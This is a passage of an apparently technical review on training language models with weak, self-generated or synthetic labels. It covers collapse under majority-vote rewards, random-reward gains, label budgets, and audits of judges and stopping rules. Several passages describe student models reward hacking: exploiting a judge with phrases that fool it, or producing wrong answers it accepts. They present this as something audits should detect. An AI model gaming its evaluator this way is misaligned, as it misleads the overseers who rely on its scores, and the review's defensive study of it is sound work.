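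The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of faithfulness, though. Full reasoning also gave the model about four times as many tokens to learn from in fine-tuning, and probably taught it new methods and longer answers, any of which could have helped. The finished instruct version of Llama, which had gained 10.8 points in the first experiment, gained nothing in this one. These runs allowed answers of 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048, so perhaps part of its earlier gain came from learning to fit its answers within the shorter limit.

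More importantly, the remedy itself relied on gold labels, because the researchers kept only reasoning that ended in the correct answer. The student could then learn from eight labels, or from none, because it had already learned from 43,500 checked solutions. The remedy isn't available for subjects without such solutions, unless reasoning learned in mathematics carries over to them.

### Collapse as a test of the student

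A developer choosing which model to train can't rely on the models' current scores. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of the open model OLMo-2 saved at different points in its pretraining. Two of them each solved 3.5% of a set of arithmetic problems. After identical training with correct rewards, one reached 8.5% in its best run and the other 55%.

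The reliable way to compare candidate models is to run the full training on each, which takes a lot of compute. He et al. propose a test that takes less compute and relies on majority voting eventually failing. They train each candidate with majority-vote answers as labels and count the steps until fewer than 1% of its rewards agree with the gold labels. They call this count the Model Collapse Step. A model with a higher count should gain more from ordinary training with gold labels.

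The test covered seven models from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. The standard for comparison was each model's improvement on AIME 2024 after training on about 17,000 gold-labelled problems. With settings chosen to speed up collapse, the models lasted 22, 14, 19, 112, 128, 172 and 195 steps. The whole test used 1.19 billion tokens, 5.6 times fewer than the 6.66 billion used in the full training runs.

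He and colleagues write that the collapse step "correlates strongly" with the gains and predicts them better than the share of problems a model can solve in many attempts. They give no correlation coefficient, so it is hard to say how accurate the predictions are. Three of the seven models collapsed within 22 steps and the other four lasted more than 100, so the collapse step could look like a good predictor just by separating these two groups, even if it couldn't rank the models within each group.

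Differences in model size could also be a problem for the test. In the same paper, Qwen3-1.7B outlasted Qwen3-4B, and a Llama-based 3B model outlasted its 8B version. It would be surprising if the smaller models were better candidates, so the test is probably safest for comparing models of similar size.

The test also needs gold labels, although He and colleagues describe it as free of them. Their formula for the share of correct rewards compares each reward with the reference answer. A developer without reference answers could probably watch for a student giving the same answer to unrelated questions, as collapsed students tend to do, but someone would need to check that this gives the same ranking.

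Still, the results fit those of Rahman and colleagues. A 1.5B Qwen model fine-tuned on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1 kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout training, while the share for the plain Qwen2.5-1.5B fell to nearly zero by step 200. The plain Llama-3.1-8B failed by step 40, and a fine-tuned version lasted longer.

### Rewards with no information

A more awkward explanation for the Qwen results is that these models improve under almost any reward. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a series of increasingly useless rewards. The model solved 49.4% of MATH-500 before training.

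| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

Rewards assigned by coin toss produced almost three quarters of the gain from gold labels, even though they contain no information about mathematics. The performance of Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed flat or fell with the useless rewards.

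Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code in its answers. Before training, it did this in 65% of answers, although it could not run the code and had to guess the output. It was right in 60.9% of those answers but in only about a third of the others. Training with most of the rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% within 15 steps. The coin-toss reward raised it more gradually, eventually to 95.6%. On average, 58% of the gain came from problems where the model switched from words to code.

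Making the model start its answer with "Let's solve this using Python" produced much of the improvement without any training, raising its score from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, because Llama lacks the skill of solving problems this way.

It is less obvious why random rewards should favour any habit, since they reward and penalise code equally often. In the 2026 revision of the paper, Shao and colleagues point to clipping, GRPO's limit on how far one batch of answers can change the probability of a token. The typical range is 0.8 to 1.2 times the old value. Rewards stop raising the probability once it is above this range, and penalties stop lowering it once it is below. A token with a probability of 90% can never reach the upper limit, which would be 108%, so only the lower limit affects it. Random rewards therefore raise its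 probability on balance, which makes the model more likely to do what it already does most often.

Without clipping, random rewards no longer helped reliably, and the outcome depended on the random seed. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this explanation. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary, it argues that the clipping effect is too small to carry a signal and that some models outside the Qwen family improve too. It argues instead that a strong model gains because few of its answers are wrong, so random rewards reinforce few mistakes.

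Mao and colleagues show that this explanation is also incomplete. They took two versions of OLMo-2, one from the end of its main pretraining and one trained on a further 5 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text. They trained both versions 16 times on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. With answers from the later version, the later model gained 13.7 points on average and the earlier one 2.9. The same number of wrong answers earned a reward for both models, so the difference must come from the models themselves.

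Results varied widely between runs and between model versions. With the earlier version's answers, one run of the later model rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Across 12 versions from this later stage of pretraining, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8. When results vary this much by chance, reporting only the best run will make a method look successful.

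Clipping can't explain the results of Rahman and colleagues, because they made only one update per batch and clipping never affects the first update. But they didn't report a run with random rewards, so it isn't clear to what extent Qwen tolerates wrong labels because it would tolerate any labels, even random ones.

### Test problems the model has already seen

Qwen may also have seen the test questions in pretraining. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest of the text for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If Qwen has also stored the answers, training might only make it more likely to recall them, as *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) hypothesizes.

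Results on newer problems support this suspicion. On AIME 2025, released after the models' training data ended, Shao and colleagues found a clear advantage for gold labels, while the other rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On AIME 2024, the coin-toss reward had raised the score by 10.2 points. Gupta and Joshi report that only correct rewards gave stable gains on a benchmark built to be clean.

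But memorised answers can't explain every gain. Mao and colleagues used synthetic arithmetic problems, so the model had no stored answers to recall, yet random rewards sometimes produced large gains. In one test, they replaced the training questions with random tokens. The best run rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run passed 23% without it. The model evidently had an unused skill that almost any training in the right context could activate.

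It is hard to tell whether Qwen and Llama differ because Qwen had more relevant pretraining or because it had memorised test questions. Qwen is unlikely to have seen the graph puzzles before, since a program generated them, and on these its reward levelled off sooner and it tolerated fewer wrong labels. Rahman and colleagues attribute this to a lack of relevant pretraining, but the result would be much the same if Qwen had memorised test questions from other tasks.

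Part of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) found that the official chat format sharply lowers the scores of Qwen's base models, which never learned to use it. Some of the later improvement therefore only recovers those lost points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which did learn the format, gained very little from the same training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat the score a model gets from a few worked examples in the prompt, which requires no training.

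### Controls for a convincing result

These findings suggest a fairly demanding standard for any claim that a model learned from a weak signal. The most important control is a second run from the same starting point with random rewards, and ideally a third that rewards only the format. The useful figure is the difference between the runs. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, majority voting produced a gain of 27.1 points but beat random rewards by only 5.7, while gold labels beat random rewards by 7.7.

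Researchers should measure the starting score with the best prompt they can find. At least one student model should come from outside the Qwen family, and some test problems should be newer than the models or come from a generator. Random rewards can make scores collapse, rise sharply, or land anywhere in between, so researchers should also run several seeds and report the average at a fixed step instead of the best checkpoint.

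Much of the evidence on self-generated rewards does not meet this standard. For majority voting, Zuo and colleagues report gains on MATH-500 of 15 points for Llama-3.1-8B and 37 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The Llama result is more persuasive, but it needs confirmation because Shao and colleagues tried the method on ten models and saw few improvements outside the Qwen family.

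## Where a small budget of gold labels does most good

A developer with a few hundred gold labels can use them to train the student, correct the judge, weight each synthetic pair, or, if they are kept out of training, measure whether training still works. Measurement should probably come first. Without gold labels, a developer can't reliably tell a good run from a collapse or find out that the judge favours long answers, and 200 labels are enough for a rough check of both. Adding 200 gold pairs to tens of thousands of synthetic ones would make little difference to training.

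### What the same money buys

*Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) compares human and synthetic data on equal budgets, whereas such comparisons usually use equal numbers of examples. A synthetic pair cost about $0.01 for helpfulness and $0.02 for summarisation. The paper estimates the cost of a human pair at $1.30, based on what an earlier project paid crowdworkers. At these prices, $1,000 buys 769 human pairs or about 98,000 synthetic helpfulness pairs.

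An 8-billion-parameter model wrote two answers to each prompt, and Qwen3-32B compared them 32 times in shuffled order. The majority verdict became the synthetic label for the pair. Three student models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then learned to imitate the preferred answers and trained on the pairs with DPO. Another language model, gpt-oss-20b, scored each student by how often its answers beat reference answers.

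Synthetic data produced most of its gains within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. For one student, Olmo-3-7B, raising the budget to $1,000 lowered the helpfulness score from 87.6% to 79.4%. Human data produced little improvement at these budgets. At $13,000, or 10,000 pairs, it overtook the best synthetic result on helpfulness for two of the three students, but it never caught up on summarisation.

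Training on a small amount of human data sometimes made a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B won 41% of summary comparisons before training, 20% after training on 230 human pairs, and 42% after training on 6,000. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that a small dataset can damage an existing skill before there is enough data to improve it. Training a student on only a few hundred gold labels carries this risk.

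Mixing the two sources didn't help either. With $13,000 to spend and 95% to 99% of it on human pairs, the mixtures almost never beat the better source alone. On summaries, Llama-3.1-8B scored between 52% and 56% with the mixtures, 59% with human data alone and 72% with synthetic data alone. Synthetic pairs are so much cheaper that spending 90% of the budget on human pairs still buys about 14 synthetic helpfulness pairs for every human one. But Banerjee and colleagues put both sources into a single training run and treated them alike, so another way of combining them could still work.

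These results may not carry over to hard tasks, because ordinary people can judge helpfulness and summaries. A language model also did the scoring, which could favour students trained on another language model's preferences. Banerjee and colleagues checked the scoring model against two of the authors on 50 comparisons per task. It agreed with them 66% to 78% of the time, about as often as the two agreed with each other.

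Human labels cost more on hard tasks. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* cost about $200 an hour, so if one comparison took 15 minutes, $13,000 would buy only 260 comparisons. At that price, there might never be enough human data to outperform synthetic data. But the synthetic labels would also be worse, because model judges are poor at ranking answers to questions they can't solve.

Labels from people also aren't always gold. One of the human datasets used preferences inferred from Reddit scores, and all three students scored lower on helpfulness after training on it than before. Cleaning the data didn't fix this.

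### Many weak labels or a few good ones

In *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, Mallen and Belrose (2024) found a mixture of weak and gold labels that did work. They trained Llama-3-8B on yes-or-no questions, first with labels from a much smaller model and then with gold labels. They set notional prices of $1 per gold label and $0.10 per weak label, and looked for the best split at each budget.

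| Budget | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

A very small budget buys too few gold labels to teach the student much, so it is better spent on weak labels. Once the student has learned most of what weak labels can teach it, the next dollar is better spent on a gold label. At $257, the best split is roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 gold ones. With a large budget, it is better to buy only gold labels.

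The order of training may explain why this mixture helped and those of Banerjee and colleagues didn't. Training on the gold labels last can correct what the student learned from the weak labels, whereas in a single shuffled run the weak labels keep influencing the student until the end.

The budgets in the table don't include the 8,000 gold labels per task used to train the small model that wrote the weak labels. A developer who had to buy those would be far past the point where weak labels are useful. The table therefore applies best when a weak supervisor already exists.

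Larger students needed fewer gold labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, either 256 or 1,024 gold labels brought out most of the knowledge in the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, but neither number reliably brought out the knowledge in the 8-billion-parameter version. GPT-4o-mini needed no more than 16. If the trend continues, a current frontier model may need only a handful of examples to pick up what a task requires, though those examples won't teach it to solve problems beyond its ability.

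In reinforcement learning, gold labels can anchor a student that otherwise learns from its own majority votes. *TraPO* (2025) uses a few labelled questions to decide which unlabelled questions have trustworthy rewards, and reports results close to full supervision with 10% of the labels. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) addresses the earlier step of choosing which questions to label. Ten per cent of a large training set can still be thousands of labels, and a student soon learns all it can from a much smaller set.

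### Steering the synthetic labels

The most obvious way to improve synthetic data is to find the wrong labels and have people fix them. *ACT as Human* (2025) recommends measuring the machine annotator's error rate and paying people to review that share of the labels, plus a buffer because no method finds every mistake. With a 10% buffer, training on the corrected labels was nearly as good as training on human labels in four of six datasets. But the cost grows with the size of the dataset. If a judge is wrong on 30% of 10,000 pairs, people have to correct at least 3,000.

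It is cheaper to learn from a few gold labels which kinds of synthetic pair to trust. Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026), in *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, give every training pair $z_i$ a weight $w_i$ and train a reward model with parameters $\theta$ on the weighted loss

$$L^w(\theta) = \sum_i w_i\,\ell(z_i;\theta)$$

All preference pairs start with equal weight. After a stretch of training, the method measures the reward model's loss on a small gold set, then works backwards through the training steps to calculate how a slightly larger weight on each pair would have changed that loss. It increases a pair's weight if more weight would have reduced the loss, decreases it if more weight would have increased the loss, and continues training.

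Driss and colleagues tried this on about 155,000 human preferences from Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. When Gemini 3 Flash labelled the same pairs, it agreed with the human labels 68% of the time, though some of the disagreement is probably noise in the human votes. Adding 110,000 Gemini labels to 45,000 human ones with equal weights produced a worse reward model than using the human labels alone, but the mixture gave the best result of all when the weights were learned.

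Weighting the data also helped with harder subjects. A reward model trained on all the human preferences had a loss of 0.663 on science, mathematics and coding pairs, barely better than the 0.693 it would get by giving both answers even odds. Learned weights reduced the loss to 0.557. The gold labels for this test came from qualified annotators or from checks of mathematical correctness.

The most useful experiment for a small budget comes from Driss and colleagues, who compared training on all the gold pairs with setting aside 250 to learn the weights and training on the rest. Setting some aside gave a lower loss at every budget they tried, from about 1,700 pairs to 6,796. They also prove, for a simple regression problem, that a gold set too small to learn the task from can still be large enough to pick out the good training examples.

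Instead of learning a separate weight for each pair, a rule with 4,609 parameters can predict the weight from embeddings (lists of numbers that represent text) of the prompt and the two answers. Driss and colleagues learned this rule with a model of half a billion parameters. It also improved reward models of up to 7 billion parameters and worked on new pairs. In principle, such a rule can reduce the effect of errors that follow a pattern, which a correction based only on the error rate can't do. However, Driss and colleagues measured the reward models on fixed test sets and didn't train students against them. During such training, a judge's score can diverge from the quality of the answers.

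### Showing the judge where it goes wrong

Gold labels can also guide the judge that writes the synthetic labels. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, did this in eight rounds. In each round, they trained a reward model on machine-labelled pairs and tested it on human-labelled ones. They then looked for unlabelled pairs similar to those it got wrong. If the reward model gave the human's choice a probability $p$, the number of similar pairs they retrieved was

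$$k = \begin{cases} 8 & \text{if } p \le 0.5 \\ \lceil 8(1-p) \rceil & \text{if } p > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

A wrong prediction added eight new pairs, and a correct one at 90% confidence added one. Several language models then labelled the new pairs, using prompts that included the human-labelled examples most similar to each pair. One gold label could therefore affect many synthetic ones.

In a test of one round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human filtering raised it by 2.3 points, and showing the language models similar human-labelled pairs added another 0.9.

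Gold labels improved the model much more when annotators made them carefully. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the gain over the starting model was 0.4 points. It rose to 1.1 when they also had notes on what the user wanted, and to 3.2 when they could use search engines, run code and consult other models. Careful labels take longer to make, so their advantage per dollar is smaller. Even so, a developer with a small budget should probably buy fewer, more careful labels.

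Other methods, such as Afzali and colleagues' small annotator, need less human work. *DIAL* (2026) corrects a panel of language-model judges with 60 to 300 human comparisons. At the smallest budgets, the human comparisons alone were often too few to give a usable estimate.

### Which pairs to send to people

If people can label only a few pairs, it seems wasteful to pick them at random. The research on better choices is contradictory, though.

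Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, had a student write eight answers to each prompt and labelled the pair that was hardest for the student to rank. This worked better than labelling random pairs, and labelling easy pairs worked worse. They also got better results by using more of the label budget in early rounds of training than in later ones.

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They drew answers from 30 models and chose pairs in which a reward model predicted a wide quality gap. The table shows percentage-point gains for students trained with DPO and for reward models trained on the same pairs.

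| How they chose the pairs | Student | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain order | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Widest plausible gap | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B, no labels | 13.7 | 10.0 |

With their methods, students trained on 5,000 to 10,000 pairs did better than students trained on 60,000 random ones. But the student did best in the last row, which used the size rule from delta learning and no labels. Paying people to confirm that a much better answer is better seems to be a poor use of gold labels in DPO. Labels were much more valuable for training a reward model.

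The two studies may differ because their answers came from different pools. Eight answers from one student probably have few wide gaps in quality between them, while answers from thirty models of different strengths have many.

A third study, *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), selected the prompts on which the student was most uncertain and then the pairs with the widest predicted margin. Across several students and judges, this gave no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. The selection method did prevent some collapses in Gemma-2B, the most fragile student.

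*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest saving in labels. Its method updates the student and the reward model after every batch of labels and uses the reward model's uncertainty to choose which pairs of answers to label next. With fewer than 20,000 labels, it matched a standard method that used 200,000. Part of the gain comes from labelling the current student's answers, since the standard method labelled only the untrained student's answers.

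In all four studies, a model labeled the pairs in place of human annotators. A model can consistently judge two very similar answers where a person might have to guess, so choosing close pairs may work less well with real people. For a few hundred labels, choosing pairs at random is a reasonable default.

A developer can also decide how many comparisons to send to people and how many to a model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) describes HyPER, a method that predicts how good the resulting reward model would be for each possible split. The paper's tests covered reward models and best-of-$n$ selection but not DPO or reinforcement learning.

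### What 200 labels can detect

Suppose a developer picks 200 pairs at random, has experts label them, and finds that the judge agrees with the experts on 140. Its measured accuracy $\hat p$ is 70%, and the 95% interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p\,(1-\hat p)}{n}} = 0.70 \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.70\times 0.30}{200}} \approx 0.70 \pm 0.06$$

The judge's true accuracy is therefore probably between 64% and 76%. That is clearly better than chance and clearly below 85%, but the audit is too small to distinguish a 70% judge from a 74% judge. Reducing the margin of error to three points would take about 900 labels.

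Changes are harder to detect because both measurements are uncertain. If the developer repeats the audit later with 200 new pairs, the difference between the two results has a margin of error of about nine points. The true drop has to be about 13 points for there to be an 80% chance of detecting it.

An audit can miss rare tricks. If 1% of the student's answers contain a phrase that fools the judge, a sample of 200 answers has a 13% chance of including none of them. At a rate of 0.1%, the chance is 82%. Training can make such a phrase common within 20 steps, so further audits are needed even after one finds nothing.

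Large systematic errors are easier to find. Suppose the longer answer is better in 100 of the 200 pairs and the shorter one in the other 100. If the judge is right on 85 of the first group and 55 of the second, its overall accuracy is still 70%. The 30-point difference between the groups has a margin of error of only 12 points, so the bias towards long answers is clear. This comparison is probably more useful than the overall accuracy, because systematic errors harm training the most.

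### Why the sample must be random

Using gold labels only on pairs where the judge seems unsure can be a good way to find mistakes, but it gives a misleading estimate of the judge's overall accuracy. Suppose a judge is confident on 80% of pairs and right on 75% of them, and is unsure on the other 20% and right on half of them. Its overall accuracy is 70%, but auditing only the unsure pairs would give an estimate of 50%.

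A developer can use confidence safely by sampling at random within each group and weighting the results by group size. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, write the estimate as

$$\hat\theta = \sum_j \pi_j\,\hat\theta_j$$

where $\pi_j$ is group $j$'s share of all the answers and $\hat\theta_j$ is the accuracy in the sample from that group. The stated confidence doesn't have to be accurate for this to work.

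Choi and colleagues tested the method by estimating GPT-5.5's accuracy on a multiple-choice exam from 200 labels. The typical error was 2.5 points when each group received labels in proportion to its size, but 4.6 points when every group received the same number, because many labels went to tiny groups. A plain random sample would have had an error of about 2.8 points, so grouping helps only a little and can easily make the estimate worse.

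Another idea is to spend the gold labels on measuring the judge's mistakes and then let the judge grade thousands of answers. If the judge accepts a share $s$ of correct answers, a share $\alpha$ of wrong ones and a share $q$ of all answers, the student's true accuracy is

$$\theta = \frac{q-\alpha}{s-\alpha}$$

For example, if a judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 40% of wrong ones and 65% of all answers, then the implied share of correct answers is 50%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends the same correction.

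Using a model as a judge rarely saves human labels. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, and this needed fewer human labels than grading the answers directly in only 6 of 56 pairings. On a similar exam with images, it never needed fewer. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but using it as the judge would have taken four times as many human labels as direct grading. When most answers are correct, a judge can be right most of the time by accepting nearly everything.

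The correction is even less suitable during training. As the student learns to produce wrong answers that the judge accepts, $\alpha$ rises towards $s$ and the denominator shrinks towards zero, so small errors in the measured rates cause large errors in the estimate.

### Fresh answers from the current student

An audit soon goes out of date because training changes the student's answers. Standard test sets can't replace an audit because they contain answers written by other models.

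*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) shows that such test sets can be misleading. It trained each judge on answers from one of three models, including the student. Every judge got better at judging new answers from the same model, but the judges trained on answers from models other than the student didn't improve the student.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* used a better procedure, comparing the judge's scores with an answer key on all 25,600 answers that the student wrote during a run. The average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the student's true accuracy for all 100 steps, so there was no sign that the student was exploiting the judge. A developer with few gold labels can make the same comparison on a sample of answers.

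The audit labels must also be used only for auditing. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026) describes adjusting a judge repeatedly until it agrees with a gold set about as well as experts agree with one another. This is a sensible way to build a judge, but after many adjustments, its agreement with that gold set will overstate how well it judges new answers.

### When to stop

If the gold labels are reference answers, a developer can use the same questions at every audit, because the student writes new answers each time and grading them costs almost nothing. A simple stopping rule would be:

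1. Before training, set aside 200 randomly chosen questions with gold labels, and don't use them to train the student, adjust the judge or weight the data.
2. At fixed intervals, have the current student answer all 200 again. Record its true accuracy and the judge's average score on the same answers.
3. Save the student whenever its accuracy reaches a new high.
4. Stop if accuracy falls below that high by more than the margin of error, or if the judge's score rises for three audits in a row without a new high in accuracy.
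5. Go back to the best saved version.

Using the same questions in each audit makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that, out of 200 answers, 12 have changed from wrong to right since the best audit and 28 from right to wrong. Accuracy has fallen by eight points, and the margin of error for that change is about six points, so training should stop. If the two audits had used separate sets of 200 questions, the margin would be about nine points and the same drop would be inconclusive.

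Frequent audits produce false alarms. If each of ten audits has a 5% chance of one, the chance of at least one can reach 40%. A false alarm does little harm here because the developer can resume from the saved version. Anyone who needs a firm guarantee can use a method designed for repeated checks, such as the one in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026). Its guarantee requires choosing at random which items people check, and it held in tests even when the judges shared most of their errors.

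The highest accuracy among ten audits also tends to be partly luck, so it slightly overstates the student's true accuracy. To report the student's final accuracy, a developer needs a second set of gold labels that wasn't used to decide when to stop.

There is some evidence that rules of this kind work. *EvalStop* (2026) stops training based on evaluation scores instead of the reward. In simulations, 98% of the runs it stopped were exploiting the reward, and it mistakenly stopped 1.5% of healthy runs. The method still needs testing on real training runs.

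Audits cost much more when the gold labels are expert judgments, because experts must read new answers each time. Five audits of 200 comparisons, at $50 per comparison, would cost $50,000. A cheaper option is to run fewer audits and have experts compare the current student's answers with those of the best saved version, without knowing which is which. If the current student wins only 35 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for its win rate is about 26% to 44%, which is enough to conclude that it has become worse.
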